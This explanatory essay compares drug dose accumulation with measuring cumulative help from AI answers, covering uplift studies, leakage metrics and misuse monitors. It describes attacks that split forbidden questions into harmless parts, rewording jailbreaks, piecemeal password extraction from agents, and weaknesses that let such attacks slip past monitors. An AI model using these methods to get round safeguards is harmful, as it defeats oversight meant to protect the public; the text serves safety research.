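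The difference in deaths between staggered and single overdoses is weak evidence that spreading out an overdose makes it more dangerous. That may well be true, and Kenneth Simpson, one of the researchers, is quoted in Chemist+Druggist's *Patients risk lives with ‘staggered’ paracetamol overdoses* as saying that "over time the damage builds up". But the staggered group was older and more likely to misuse alcohol, and Nicholas Buckley, a toxicologist whom McNamara interviewed, added that these patients tended to reach hospital later. When Craig and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the staggered pattern did not independently predict death. Late arrival did predict death or a liver transplant. Among patients with a single overdose, those who arrived after more than 24 hours had 2.25 times the odds of either outcome.

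Another problem is that the study included only patients who already had severe liver injury. It left out people who took a staggered overdose and recovered at home or never became ill, so it can't show which pattern of overdose is more likely to injure the liver.

A smaller Belgian study has the same limitations. *Pattern of Paracetamol Poisoning* (Castanares-Zapatero, Dinant and colleagues, 2018) followed 90 patients with liver injury and found that 7 of 35 died after multiple ingestions, compared with 2 of 55 after a single one. The multiple-ingestion group was on average 12 years older, with more alcohol abuse and fatty liver disease. Both studies found that these patients are at high risk, but neither separates the effect of the dosing pattern from the effect of the patients' condition.

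After a single paracetamol overdose, doctors plot the patient's blood level against the hours since the overdose, and give the antidote acetylcysteine if the point is above a line on the chart. *Impact of Amending the Acetylcysteine Marketing Authorisation on Treatment of Paracetamol Overdose* describes the original line, which falls from 200 mg per litre at 4 hours to 30 mg per litre at 15 hours. Other versions of the line are 25% or 50% lower. The line falls because the body is removing the drug, so a modest level many hours after the overdose implies a much higher one earlier.

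A patient with a level of 40 may have swallowed several doses, the first 15 hours ago and the last 4 hours ago. That level is above the line if time is counted from the first dose, but far below it if counted from the last. Neither reading is right, because the chart is designed for paracetamol taken all at once. The liver may already have cleared most of the early doses from the blood by breaking them down, which produces the toxic by-product. A low level therefore doesn't show that the liver is unharmed.

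For staggered overdoses, doctors do not rely on the chart. *Randomised open label exploratory, safety and tolerability study with calmangafodipir* describes British practice, which is to start the antidote if the patient reports a total dose that could be toxic and to review the decision when the blood results arrive. *Management of pharmaceutical and recreational drug poisoning* contains similar expert advice. In these cases the total dose is a better measure of exposure than the blood level, but doctors can only estimate it roughly because they depend on the patient's memory and honesty. Buckley acknowledged that some patients would not report what they had taken.

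### Eight chemicals below their own effect levels

The cases so far involve repeated exposure to one substance or, for doxorubicin, to closely related ones. A person can also receive small amounts of many substances, each too small to have a noticeable effect alone. Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, tested whether such amounts can act together. They used eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, and yeast cells engineered to change colour when something activates an oestrogen receptor.

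Kortenkamp explains the procedure in the conference talk *Endocrine Disruption*. The team first measured how the yeast responded to each chemical alone at a range of concentrations. From these measurements they estimated the concentration of each chemical that would produce 1% of the maximum effect, an effect too small to measure directly. They then mixed all eight chemicals, each at half its estimated concentration. The mixture had a clear effect, although none of the chemicals would have had a detectable effect alone at that concentration.

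The team compared the result with three rules for predicting a combined effect:

- Effect summation adds up the effects of the separate chemicals.
- Independent action treats the chemicals like separate chances of the same event. If each produces a fraction *e* of the maximum effect, *m* of them produce 1 − (1 − *e*)*ᵐ*.
- Concentration addition treats the chemicals as stronger and weaker versions of one substance. It adds the concentrations, adjusted for strength, and only then reads the effect off the curve.

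Concentration addition predicted the result very well, while the other two rules greatly underestimated it because of the shape of the curves. Suppose all eight chemicals follow the same S-shaped curve, on which doubling a very low concentration quadruples the effect. At half the concentration that causes a 1% effect, each chemical has an effect of about 0.25%, and the eight effects add up to 2%. But the eight concentrations add up to four times the 1% concentration, where the curve gives an effect of about 14%. If the effect were proportional to the concentration, adding effects and adding concentrations would give the same prediction.

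The "nothing" in the paper's title can include a real effect. Toxicologists define a no-observed-effect level as the highest tested concentration whose effect they can't distinguish from none, and in a noisy experiment they can miss a large effect. In a different test, Kortenkamp found that the no-observed-effect level of one pesticide corresponded to about 9% of the maximum response. Even under independent action, 100 substances with an effect of 1% each would together produce 63% of the maximum. The experiment used yeast in a dish, which does not absorb and clear chemicals as an animal does, and Kortenkamp agreed with a questioner that the result might not carry over to whole bodies.

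The effects of the eight chemicals add up because they all activate the same receptor, so any of them can replace another if the experimenter adjusts for strength. Leaving one out makes the effect somewhat smaller, and a large enough amount of one alone would produce the same effect as all eight. Information doesn't add up this way when every piece is required. If a harmful project needs pieces of information A to E, ten answers about A can't make up for a missing answer about E, so a sum of the answers would misrepresent how close the person is to completing the project.

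### When to use a level and when to use a running total

A simple model connects the drug cases. Let *H* be the damage that the body has not yet repaired. Suppose the drug causes new damage in proportion to its concentration *C*, and the body repairs a fixed fraction of the existing damage per hour. Then

d*H*/d*t* = *aC* − *rH*,

where *a* is the rate at which the drug causes damage and *r* is the repair rate. This is the one-compartment model again, with damage in place of the drug and repair in place of elimination.

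If the body repairs none of the damage, *r* is zero and *H* equals *a* times the total AUC since the first dose, so every dose still counts after the drug has gone. Doxorubicin's late effect on the heart is close to this case. If repair is fast, *H* stays near *aC*/*r*, so the damage rises and falls with the drug level. Between these extremes, older exposure counts for less than recent exposure. With a repair half-life of 30 days, an eighth of the damage from a dose remains after 90 days.

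Repair also creates a threshold concentration. Suppose the patient becomes ill when *H* exceeds some limit *L*. A steady concentration below *rL*/*a* never brings *H* up to the limit, however long it lasts. Without repair, any steady concentration above zero eventually causes illness, and lowering the concentration only delays it.

Vancomycin shows why reversibility needs a careful definition. Doctors set the dose by the drug's level in the blood, yet Rybak and colleagues note that many patients, especially the critically ill, never fully recover from the kidney injury. The level is still useful if the kidneys can repair the minor damage that occurs within the recommended range and lasting injury begins only when repair falls behind. Harm should therefore count as reversible, and be tracked by the drug's level, if the body repairs the damage from one dose before the next dose adds to it.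 Otherwise, the right measure is a running total that includes doses the body cleared long ago.

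## How much one answer contributes

A running total of exposure needs a unit for what each answer contributes. Drugs can be measured in milligrams, so two 100 mg tablets contain 200 mg regardless of who takes them or in what order. AI answers have no such obvious unit. Length is a poor measure because one sentence may settle a question that ten pages leave open. A monitor could instead use a classifier's suspicion score, count completed items on a checklist, or estimate leakage, which is how much an answer raises the recipient's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question.

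### Suspicion scores and checklists

Providers already calculate suspicion scores, which need only the text of the exchange. But a suspicion score estimates how likely the text is to be harmful rather than how much it helps. An angry message full of threats might score 0.9 without teaching anyone anything, while a precise, useful answer about piece C might score 0.05.

Adding these scores together makes the problem worse. The person who collects pieces A to E at 0.05 each has a total of 0.25. A student who asks 200 homework questions at 0.01 each has a total of 2, eight times as much. The sum mostly measures how often someone uses the model. Isak and Dressman also object to a single harm score because nobody can tell in advance which harmless-looking answer will matter. Piece A becomes significant only when the same person also has the others, and by then a monitor that stored only a score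 no longer has the content of the answer.

A checklist tracks content, but it needs more input. An expert must list what a person needs to complete each harmful project, and a judge must read the model's outputs and decide which items they supply. Isak and Dressman wrote such lists for their two test tasks. The judge can verify each item separately, all items count equally, and the share completed approximates how much of the project the attacker has. They wanted a graded measure because a pass-or-fail test would treat someone with most of the pieces the same as someone with none. Their judge was a language model, and they had to remove its safety filters, which would have blocked the material.

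On a five-item list, an answer that supplies piece A adds one fifth to the score, and a second answer about A adds nothing. That is sensible, but the equal weights are questionable, and Isak and Dressman suggest varying them in future work. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks) describes a test in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a long laboratory protocol. Graders used a 96-point scale that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Biologists who used the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, and none produced a complete protocol. A protocol could therefore earn most of the points and still be useless. Counting items measures progress fairly only if the missing items are about as easy to get as the completed ones.

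### The leakage formula

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure help as a change in belief. Take a forbidden question with a known correct answer. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the recipient gives to that answer before using the model, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. Then

leakage = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁/*p*₀).

Glukhov and colleagues got these probabilities by using a small language model as the attacker. They gave it multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct option before and after it questioned a larger, guarded model. Whatever the attacker could already answer does not count against the larger model.

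The second factor, log(*p*₁/*p*₀), is a standard measure of information on its own. Glukhov and colleagues added the weight *p*₁ because the log ratio depends only on how many times larger the belief has become. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 both multiply the belief by nine, so both score 2.20 in natural logarithms. But the first recipient is now fairly sure of the right answer, while the second still gives it less than a 1% chance. Multiplying by *p*₁ changes the scores to 1.98 and 0.02.

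The weight also means that the scores no longer add up. Suppose a question has four options and the recipient starts by guessing, with a belief of 0.25. One answer raises the belief to 0.5, and another raises it to 0.9:

| Change in belief | Leakage | Plain log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| 0.25 to 0.9 in one step | 1.15 | 1.28 |

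The two leakage scores add up to 0.28 less than the score for the whole rise. This is because the first step, which has a log ratio of 0.69, receives a weight of 0.5 when scored alone and 0.9 when scored as part of the whole rise. The difference in weight, 0.4, multiplied by 0.69 is 0.28.

Smaller steps make the gap larger. A tiny rise d*p* from a belief of *p* has a log ratio of about d*p*/*p*, so its leakage is about *p* × d*p*/*p* = d*p*. If the belief climbs in many tiny steps, the sum of the scores approaches *p*₁ − *p*₀, which here is 0.65. An attacker who splits a question finely enough could cut the summed score from 1.15 to nearly 0.65 and still learn exactly as much. The sum can also be too high. If a misleading answer lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.25 and a correction restores it, the two steps score −0.17 and 0.35, a total of 0.17 even though the belief is unchanged overall.

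A monitor can avoid both errors by scoring the whole history at once, from the original *p*₀ to the latest belief. Glukhov and colleagues do this in their experiments, and they also derive an upper bound on leakage over many queries. Plain log ratios add up across answers because each step starts from the belief where the last one ended, so the intermediate values cancel. But if a monitor scores every answer as though the recipient were still at 0.25, it will count the same information again each time the model repeats it. Even the additive unit therefore requires an up-to-date estimate of what the recipient believes, whereas a pharmacist can weigh a tablet without knowing what the patient took before.

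An attack can also leak more information while raising fewer flags. Glukhov and colleagues compared splitting a forbidden question into harmless parts with a jailbreak that repeatedly rewords a request to get past the model's safeguards. On the biology questions, average leakage was 0.95 for splitting and 0.43 for the jailbreak with one small attacking model, and 0.59 and 0.28 with another. The safety filter flagged splitting less often, at 0.34 flags per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak with the first model, and 0.03 compared with 0.13 with the second. A monitor that added up flags would have rated splitting as less serious than the jailbreak, although splitting leaked more.

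The main limitation of leakage is that a provider can rarely calculate it for a real user. The calculation requires a forbidden question with a known answer, and it requires the user's beliefs, which users rarely state. A provider could measure the effect on a small reference model instead, but the result might not apply to the user.

### Experts, novices and the fraction absorbed

Someone who already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05 in leakage, however good the model's answer is, while someone who starts at 0.25 can gain up to 1.39. The same text can therefore help a novice far more than an expert.

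Pharmacologists multiply a dose by *F*, the fraction that reaches the bloodstream. The equivalent fraction for an AI answer depends on how much of the answer is new to the recipient and how much of it the recipient can use. When one is high, the other is often low. An expert could use nearly all of an answer but already knows most of it, while a novice finds almost all of it new but much of it hard to apply.

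Some evidence supports each effect. More than a dozen specialists tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic, and several independently concluded that it helps users most in the areas they know least, though one cautioned that people may simply not notice errors outside their own field. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices using AI models often did worse than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices who could consult several models scored 25%, about half as much.

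On another test, Humanity's Last Exam, the novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Taken literally, the ratio of these scores would be an absorbed fraction above 1, which is impossible for a drug. People can combine answers from several models with their own reasoning and searches, so they are less passive than a body absorbing a drug. The novices' score may also be inflated, because a few participants found some of the test questions posted in full online.

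The number of queries is a poor guide to how much a person absorbs. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report that novices with access to AI models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 each over the trial. Those who exchanged more text with the models were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers analysed this. Hong and colleagues say this is evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. That is fair if the dose is the amount of text, but the estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.71 to 2.73). Struggling novices may also ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against measuring exposure by text volume than against the idea that useful answers accumulate.

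### Information that is available elsewhere

Much of the information in a model's answers is also in textbooks and on websites. If a person could have found piece A in five minutes with a search engine, it seems wrong to count all of piece A against the model. The usual solution is to measure uplift, which is what a person can do with the model's help beyond what they could do without it. Information that is equally easy to get elsewhere then adds nothing to the score. The remaining difficulty is choosing and measuring the baseline, or what the person could do without the model.

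*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers name the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the counterfactual (what people would use instead). An uplift figure means little without these details. Recent studies have mostly compared people who have AI models with people who have only the internet, and keeping the second group free of AI takes some effort. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search setting that hides Google's AI summaries, and they logged use of the AI models on their own platform, but they could not rule out use elsewhere. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. Their control group could read discussion forums but not post questions.

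The results depend heavily on the outcome measured. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, and access to AI models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. Only ten people answered most of the question sets. On one long task, the models gave no advantage. The control group scored 58% and the group with AI scored 53%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for that task. This weakly supports the objection, since the model seems to add little once someone has the right source. The support is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

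OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Uplift was much harder to find when Hong and colleagues measured physical work in a laboratory. Their eight-week trial in mid-2025 randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or with AI models. Four of the 77 with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

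Some of this shortfall came from bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been 41% rather than 21%, and lack of manual skill may have stopped fewer people than the original count suggested. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 result probably understates what novices could do with newer models.

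Good answers do not guarantee uplift either. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased Amazon model and others an ordinary search engine. A third group planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Specialists graded all the plans without knowing which had involved the model. To count as material, the improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones.

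The specialists rated the instructions as expert-level in 69% of the chemical and 68% of the radiological cases, but only the radiological field showed material uplift. A monitor that graded only the outputs would have scored the two fields as about equally dangerous. Nobody carried out the instructions, so the ratings reflect the specialists' judgement of what would work. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in a repeat test.

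The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year's best model adds 5 points to what a novice can do. Measured against the previous year's model, every release has an uplift of 5 and none looks alarming, but after four years novices are 20 points more capable. A fixed baseline shows the whole increase. A current baseline better predicts what refusing a particular answer would achieve, because a refusal accomplishes little if another company's model will answer. But every company could use the same argument to justify answering.

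No provider can run an eight-week trial for every answer it gives, so a monitor would have to assume a typical recipient, such as a science undergraduate with a search engine, and estimate what the answer adds for that person. The estimate will be too high for experts, and it may be too low for someone who needs only the last of five pieces.

### Intent and capability

A suspicion score often mixes intent, which is what a person wants to do, with capability, which is what the person is now able to do. A monitor infers intent mainly from the request and capability from the output, including anything an agent has done with its tools.

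Isak and Dressman argue for tracking capability because intent is easy to disguise. Anyone can claim to be a student working on a class project, and a monitor that relies on intent fails once the attacker finds a convincing story. The output is harder to disguise because the attacker needs it to work. A person can ask for piece C in many ways, but the answer still has to contain C. Their detector, Magnet, therefore records the capabilities a user has obtained.

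But capability alone is not enough to tell a professional from an attacker who has received the same five answers. Signs of intent can also warn of misuse before the model has given any help. If someone asks for the whole project and the model refuses, that person gains nothing and the dose is zero. The refused request is still good evidence about why the same person asks about piece A the next day, but a record of capability would omit it.

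One way to estimate an answer's expected harm is to multiply the probability that the person intends harm by the amount the answer raises their chance of success. Suppose a professional has a one-in-a-million chance of intending harm, and an answer would raise their chance of success by 20 percentage points. A second person has a one-in-a-hundred chance of intending harm, and an answer would raise their chance of success by only 1 point. The second answer has 500 times the expected harm, even though it helps less. The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of intent, which is the input an attacker can most easily manipulate.

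Isak and Dressman prefer to keep the two signals separate so that each organisation can set its own limits. They would treat a request to build a tool for flooding servers as an attack if it came from an untrusted web page that an agent was reading, even if the request sounded innocent. A combined score might hide the dangerous set of capabilities that a trusted employee could accumulate with a plausible reason for every request.

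## Rules for adding answers together

A monitor that scores every answer still needs a rule for combining the scores. Simple addition works for most drugs, but the value of an answer depends on which answers the person already has. A second explanation of piece A adds little, and piece E may be far more useful to someone who already has pieces A to D.

### Five rules and two users

Suppose a monitor scores each answer about the five-piece project at 0.2 because each supplies one of the five pieces. One user, the repeater, receives pieces A, A, A, B and C. Another, the collector, receives A, B, C, D and E. Only the collector can carry out the project.

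| Rule | Repeater (A, A, A, B, C) | Collector (A, B, C, D, E) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Union of distinct pieces | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Bound on total leakage | 1.0 plus a term for dependence | 1.0 plus a term for dependence |

Taking the highest score works when one answer can be dangerous alone, but it ignores all the other answers. An average puts short and long histories on the same scale. A sum grows with every answer, so it gives the right total for the collector but wrongly counts the repeater as finished too. The bound on total leakage is an upper limit on what five answers could reveal, and it is much the same whoever receives them.

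Only the union, which counts each distinct piece once, separates the two users. Isak and Dressman use a version of it in their detector. They found that methods that compress a user's history into a single dimension are poorly suited to the problem, because noisy content can hide the relevant signal.

To use the union, a monitor has to recognise piece A in any wording. Cynthia Dwork's *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis* describes the same difficulty with databases. If a database's query language is rich enough, no program can always tell whether two differently worded queries are equivalent. A classifier can guess, but if it takes two wordings of A for different pieces, the repeater looks more dangerous than they are, and if it takes D for another version of A, the collector looks safer than they are.

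### Why an average never rises

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, examines software that sits between users and a model and checks each message for suspicious phrases. A natural way to score a whole conversation is a weighted average that gives later messages more weight. If message *i* has score *sᵢ* and weight *wᵢ*, the average is

(*s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂ + … + *sₙwₙ*)/(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*).

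If every message has the same score *s*, then *s* factors out of the numerator, the sums of the weights cancel, and the average is *s* for any *n*. Twenty equally suspicious messages in a row therefore score the same as one.

The proof extends to unequal scores. A weighted average cannot exceed the highest score, because replacing every score with the highest one cannot lower the average and makes it equal to that score. So if every query scores below the threshold, the average does too, and an averaging rule with the same threshold never flags a user whom the highest-score rule misses.

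Corll's replacement starts from the highest score and adds to it:

score = highest score + 0.45 × (share of messages that match a suspicious pattern) + bonuses.

The software caps the score at 1 and blocks the conversation at 0.7. The bonuses are 0.15 for each extra category of suspicious phrase, 0.2 if the scores climb steadily over at least three messages, and 0.7 if the user keeps resending nearly the same message. In one of Corll's examples, four messages each score 0.5 for trying to make the model adopt a different role. Their average is 0.5, so the older rule lets them through. The new score is 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95, so the software blocks the conversation.

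Corll tested the formula on 10,654 conversations. It caught 534 of 588 attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.20%. Most of the harmless conversations were real, but the attacks were synthetic, and Corll assembled nearly all of them from phrases in an existing collection of attack prompts. Recall depended heavily on the factor that the formula sets at 0.45. When Corll raised it from 0.375 to 0.4 in a trial, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a group of attacks with a highest score of 0.3 then reached exactly 0.7.

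Recall was 0% on two other datasets, whose attacks use innocuous language. Corll left these datasets out of the main result because phrase matching cannot detect such attacks. They are the more relevant test for distributed misuse, since a person collecting A to E has no reason to use a suspicious phrase.

The formula also accumulates less than its name suggests, because it uses the share of matching messages rather than their number. Four out of four and twenty out of twenty both score 0.95 in the role example, unless a bonus applies. Harmless messages lower the share, so if the same four messages appear among ten, the score is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the conversation goes through. The repeater and the collector would both score 0.65 if all their messages matched one category. The bonus for extra categories resembles a union, but it counts kinds of suspicious phrase rather than pieces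 of a project.

Corll also draws on CUSUM, which detects change in a series of measurements by adding up how far each one exceeds an expected value. This stops the student with 200 homework questions from outscoring the person who collects A to E. If the expected score is 0.02, the student's questions, at 0.01 each, add nothing, while the collector's five questions, at 0.05 each, add 0.03 apiece, or 0.15 in total. The repeater and the collector would still get the same score.

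### A ceiling on what several answers can leak

Glukhov and colleagues proved a bound on total leakage. Suppose a safeguard guarantees that no single answer has an expected leakage above ε. Then the expected leakage from *k* separate answers is at most

*k*ε + a term for the dependence between the answers.

The theorem covers an attacker who opens a new session for each question, so the safeguard cannot use earlier sessions. It limits the average leakage over the possible answers, so a particular set of answers can leak more. It also assumes the questions are fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can read one answer before choosing the next question.

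The case of two answers shows where the extra term comes from. Let *X* be the answer to the forbidden question and let *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ be the model's two replies. Write *I*(*X*; *Y*) for mutual information, the average amount that one quantity reveals about another. If every possible value of *X* counts, then

*I*(*X*; *Y*₁, *Y*₂) = *I*(*X*; *Y*₁) + *I*(*X*; *Y*₂) + *I*(*Y*₁; *Y*₂ | *X*) − *I*(*Y*₁; *Y*₂).

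The third term on the right, the dependence term, measures how much the replies still reveal about each other once *X* is known. The last term is the overlap between the replies. Glukhov and colleagues drop it in their proof, which is valid for an upper limit because the overlap can only reduce the total.

Repeated replies are a case of pure overlap. Suppose the secret is the result of a fair coin flip, which is one bit, and two replies both state it correctly. Each reply reveals 1 bit on its own, the dependence term is zero and the overlap is 1 bit, so the total is 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1 bit. The theorem's ceiling of 2 bits is correct, but it is twice the real leakage.

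Suppose the secret is whether two coins landed the same way up, and each reply reveals how a different coin landed. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the secret, but together they reveal it completely. The sum is 0 + 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Since ε can be zero, *k*ε can be zero, and the dependence term then accounts for all the leakage.

According to Glukhov and colleagues, the term is zero if the replies are independent, or fully determined, once the correct forbidden answer is known. This could happen if the question has one true answer and every reply follows from it. The coins fail this condition because knowing that they match does not reveal how either one landed. A monitor that relied on *k*ε alone could therefore miss replies that reveal something only in combination.

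A safeguard also has to enforce ε. Glukhov and colleagues propose random refusal, in which the model answers with a probability equal to ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak. If that maximum is 0.5 and ε is 0.05, the model answers one question in ten, and honest users get a tenth of the usual benefit wherever the safeguard applies. An attacker who asks the same question in ten sessions has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. The expected leakage is about 0.33, which is within the ten-query limit of 0.5 (10 × 0.05) but more than six times the single-query limit.

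### How differential privacy adds up losses

The most complete rules for adding answers together come from research on databases. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) describes an employer who can ask a health insurer how many employees have a certain medical condition. The answer was 416 yesterday and is 417 today, after one new person joined. The employer learns little about the new employee from either number alone, but can infer from the increase that this person has the condition.

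Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. The noise must be large enough to hide whether any one person's data is in the database. For every possible set of outputs, it requires

P(output with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it),

and the same with the two sides exchanged. Here ε measures how much privacy one query can cost. With ε = 0.1, no output is more than about 10.5% likelier with the person's data than without it. For a simple count, noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough, which here is 10. The insurer might report 420 one day and 415 the next, and the difference would no longer identify anyone.

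Composition theorems give the cost of several queries together. In basic composition the costs simply add, so 100 queries at 0.1 cost at most 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, that guarantee is almost worthless. Advanced composition gives a better limit for long series of queries:

total ε = *k*ε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)),

where δ′ is a small probability that the guarantee fails. For 100 queries at 0.1 with δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the two parts are 1.05 and 5.26, a total of about 6.3.

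| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |

Both limits are valid, so an analyst can use whichever is smaller. For ten queries, the plain sum is smaller. For longer series, the advanced limit grows more slowly because its main part increases with the square root of the number of queries. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly tighter formula that gives about 5.8 for the same 100 queries.

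### Filters and odometers

These theorems assume that someone has chosen the number of queries and the privacy loss allowed for each before the first answer. In practice, analysts and people who query AI models decide what to ask next after seeing earlier answers. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced two tools for this situation. A filter stops the queries before the total loss exceeds a budget. An odometer has no budget and reports a running upper limit on the loss so far.

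*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) explains that the simplest filter adds up the privacy loss from each query and permits queries as long as the total, ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ, stays within the budget. If the budget is 1 and three queries have used 0.3 each, a fourth may use 0.1 but not 0.2. An odometer would show the running totals of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and leave the decision to someone else. Doctors use much the same rule as the filter when they cap a patient's lifetime dose of doxorubicin. The budget has to cover the whole period of concern, since one that renewed every day would permit 365 times as much in a year.

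Rogers and colleagues proved that plain addition still works when the analyst chooses each query's limit along the way, because every query stays within its own limit whatever came before. Putting the chosen limits into the advanced composition formula does not always work, because that formula relies on noise averaging out, and an analyst who sees how the noise has fallen can adjust the next query. Whitehouse and colleagues later built filters that match advanced composition even when the analyst chooses limits this way. Odometers have to be somewhat less precise, because their bound on the total must hold at every moment, not only when a preset budget runs out.

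Filters also differ in how much information they use. In *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) compared filters that use only the rules for releasing data, filters that also use a record of which mechanism ran at each step, and filters that use the actual questions and answers. In some cases, a filter with more information can allow arbitrarily more answers under the same guarantee. This favours monitors that read what a user has received over monitors that only count queries.

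Reading the answers to decide when to stop has its own risk. Taylor and colleagues warn that some natural stopping rules based on the actual loss break the guarantee, because the stopping point then depends on what the answers revealed. Dwork notes that when a system checks each query against earlier ones, a refusal can itself disclose something. If an AI model answers A to D and then refuses E, the user may infer that E is the important piece.

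### Why the saving depends on noise

The advanced limit is lower than the sum because random errors partly cancel. For example, a simple private mechanism for reporting a yes-or-no fact with ε = 0.1 gives the true answer 52.5% of the time and the false one 47.5%. Each reply raises or lowers the log odds of the true answer by 0.1. The average change is an increase of only 0.005, so the expected total after 100 replies is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. The total would reach 10, the limit under basic composition, only if all 100 replies were the same.

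An AI model that can supply piece A normally gives it correctly each time, and random word selection changes the phrasing more than the fact. The first answer reveals the fact and later ones add almost nothing, so there are no opposing errors to cancel. Models do make mistakes, but nobody has set their error rate to hide a particular fact, and an attacker can often check an answer elsewhere. The square-root saving therefore doesn't apply to ordinary answers. A provider that wants a guaranteed limit has to assume that worst-case leakages add up and also allow for dependence.

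Repeating a question can also defeat noise. If the insurer adds fresh noise to every reply, the employer can ask the same question many times and average the replies to recover the true count. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) found a similar pattern when companies disguise their prices and costs before sending them to a language model. Each of 60 test firms asked 16 questions about the same numbers. An attacker recovered more of the numbers with each added question when the firm used a new secret key or fresh noise every time, but only about as much as from a single question when the firm kept one secret for the whole series.

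Reusing the same noise does not always protect a database, because an analyst can ask for the same information in other ways. The amount of noise has to grow with the number of questions. Dwork (2011) states the limit in a tutorial: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy."

Adding calibrated randomness to a language model's answers is possible but takes substantial resources. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who want help from a large cloud model without showing it a private document. A small model on the user's own computer reads the document and nudges the cloud model's choice of words. The system records the size of each nudge in nats, a unit of information, and stops nudging when the total reaches the answer's limit. If each answer has a limit of β, *n* answers about the same document can reveal at most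 *n*β beyond what a public reference process would.

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on school mathematics problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud model. With no limit on leakage, it raised the smallest local model's accuracy from 41% to 83%. A leakage budget of 16 nats or less removed nearly all the benefit of the private numbers, while a budget of 64 nats preserved about two-thirds of it. A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats, so a budget small enough to protect a short secret was too small to help much on these problems.

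The system can measure leakage because it has a reference for an answer that uses no private information. To apply the same method to hazardous knowledge, a provider would need a reference model that lacks that knowledge but is otherwise just as capable. Differential privacy also has a different purpose. It hides facts about individuals so that people can safely learn general facts from a database, and hazardous scientific knowledge consists of general facts. Filters and odometers are good models for tracking accumulated exposure, but their guarantees do not carry over to hazardous knowledge.

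### A leakage budget without a guarantee

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, applied a budget to ordinary model outputs from agents that hold passwords and other credentials. An attacker might persuade such an agent to reveal a password one character at a time, so that each reply looks harmless. Their monitor, NIMBUS, estimates how many bits each reply reveals about the secret and adds them up over the conversation. It removes suspicious parts of a reply when the total reaches 90% of the budget, and blocks the reply at 100%.

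To make the estimate, a small trained model compares the real secret with 16 decoys and scores how well each one fits the reply. The more clearly the real secret stands out, the more the reply has revealed. This method assigns at most log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, to one reply, even if the reply contains the whole password. With a budget of 10 bits, NIMBUS needs at least three replies before it blocks anything. Chauhan and Revankar rely on other detectors to catch large leaks.

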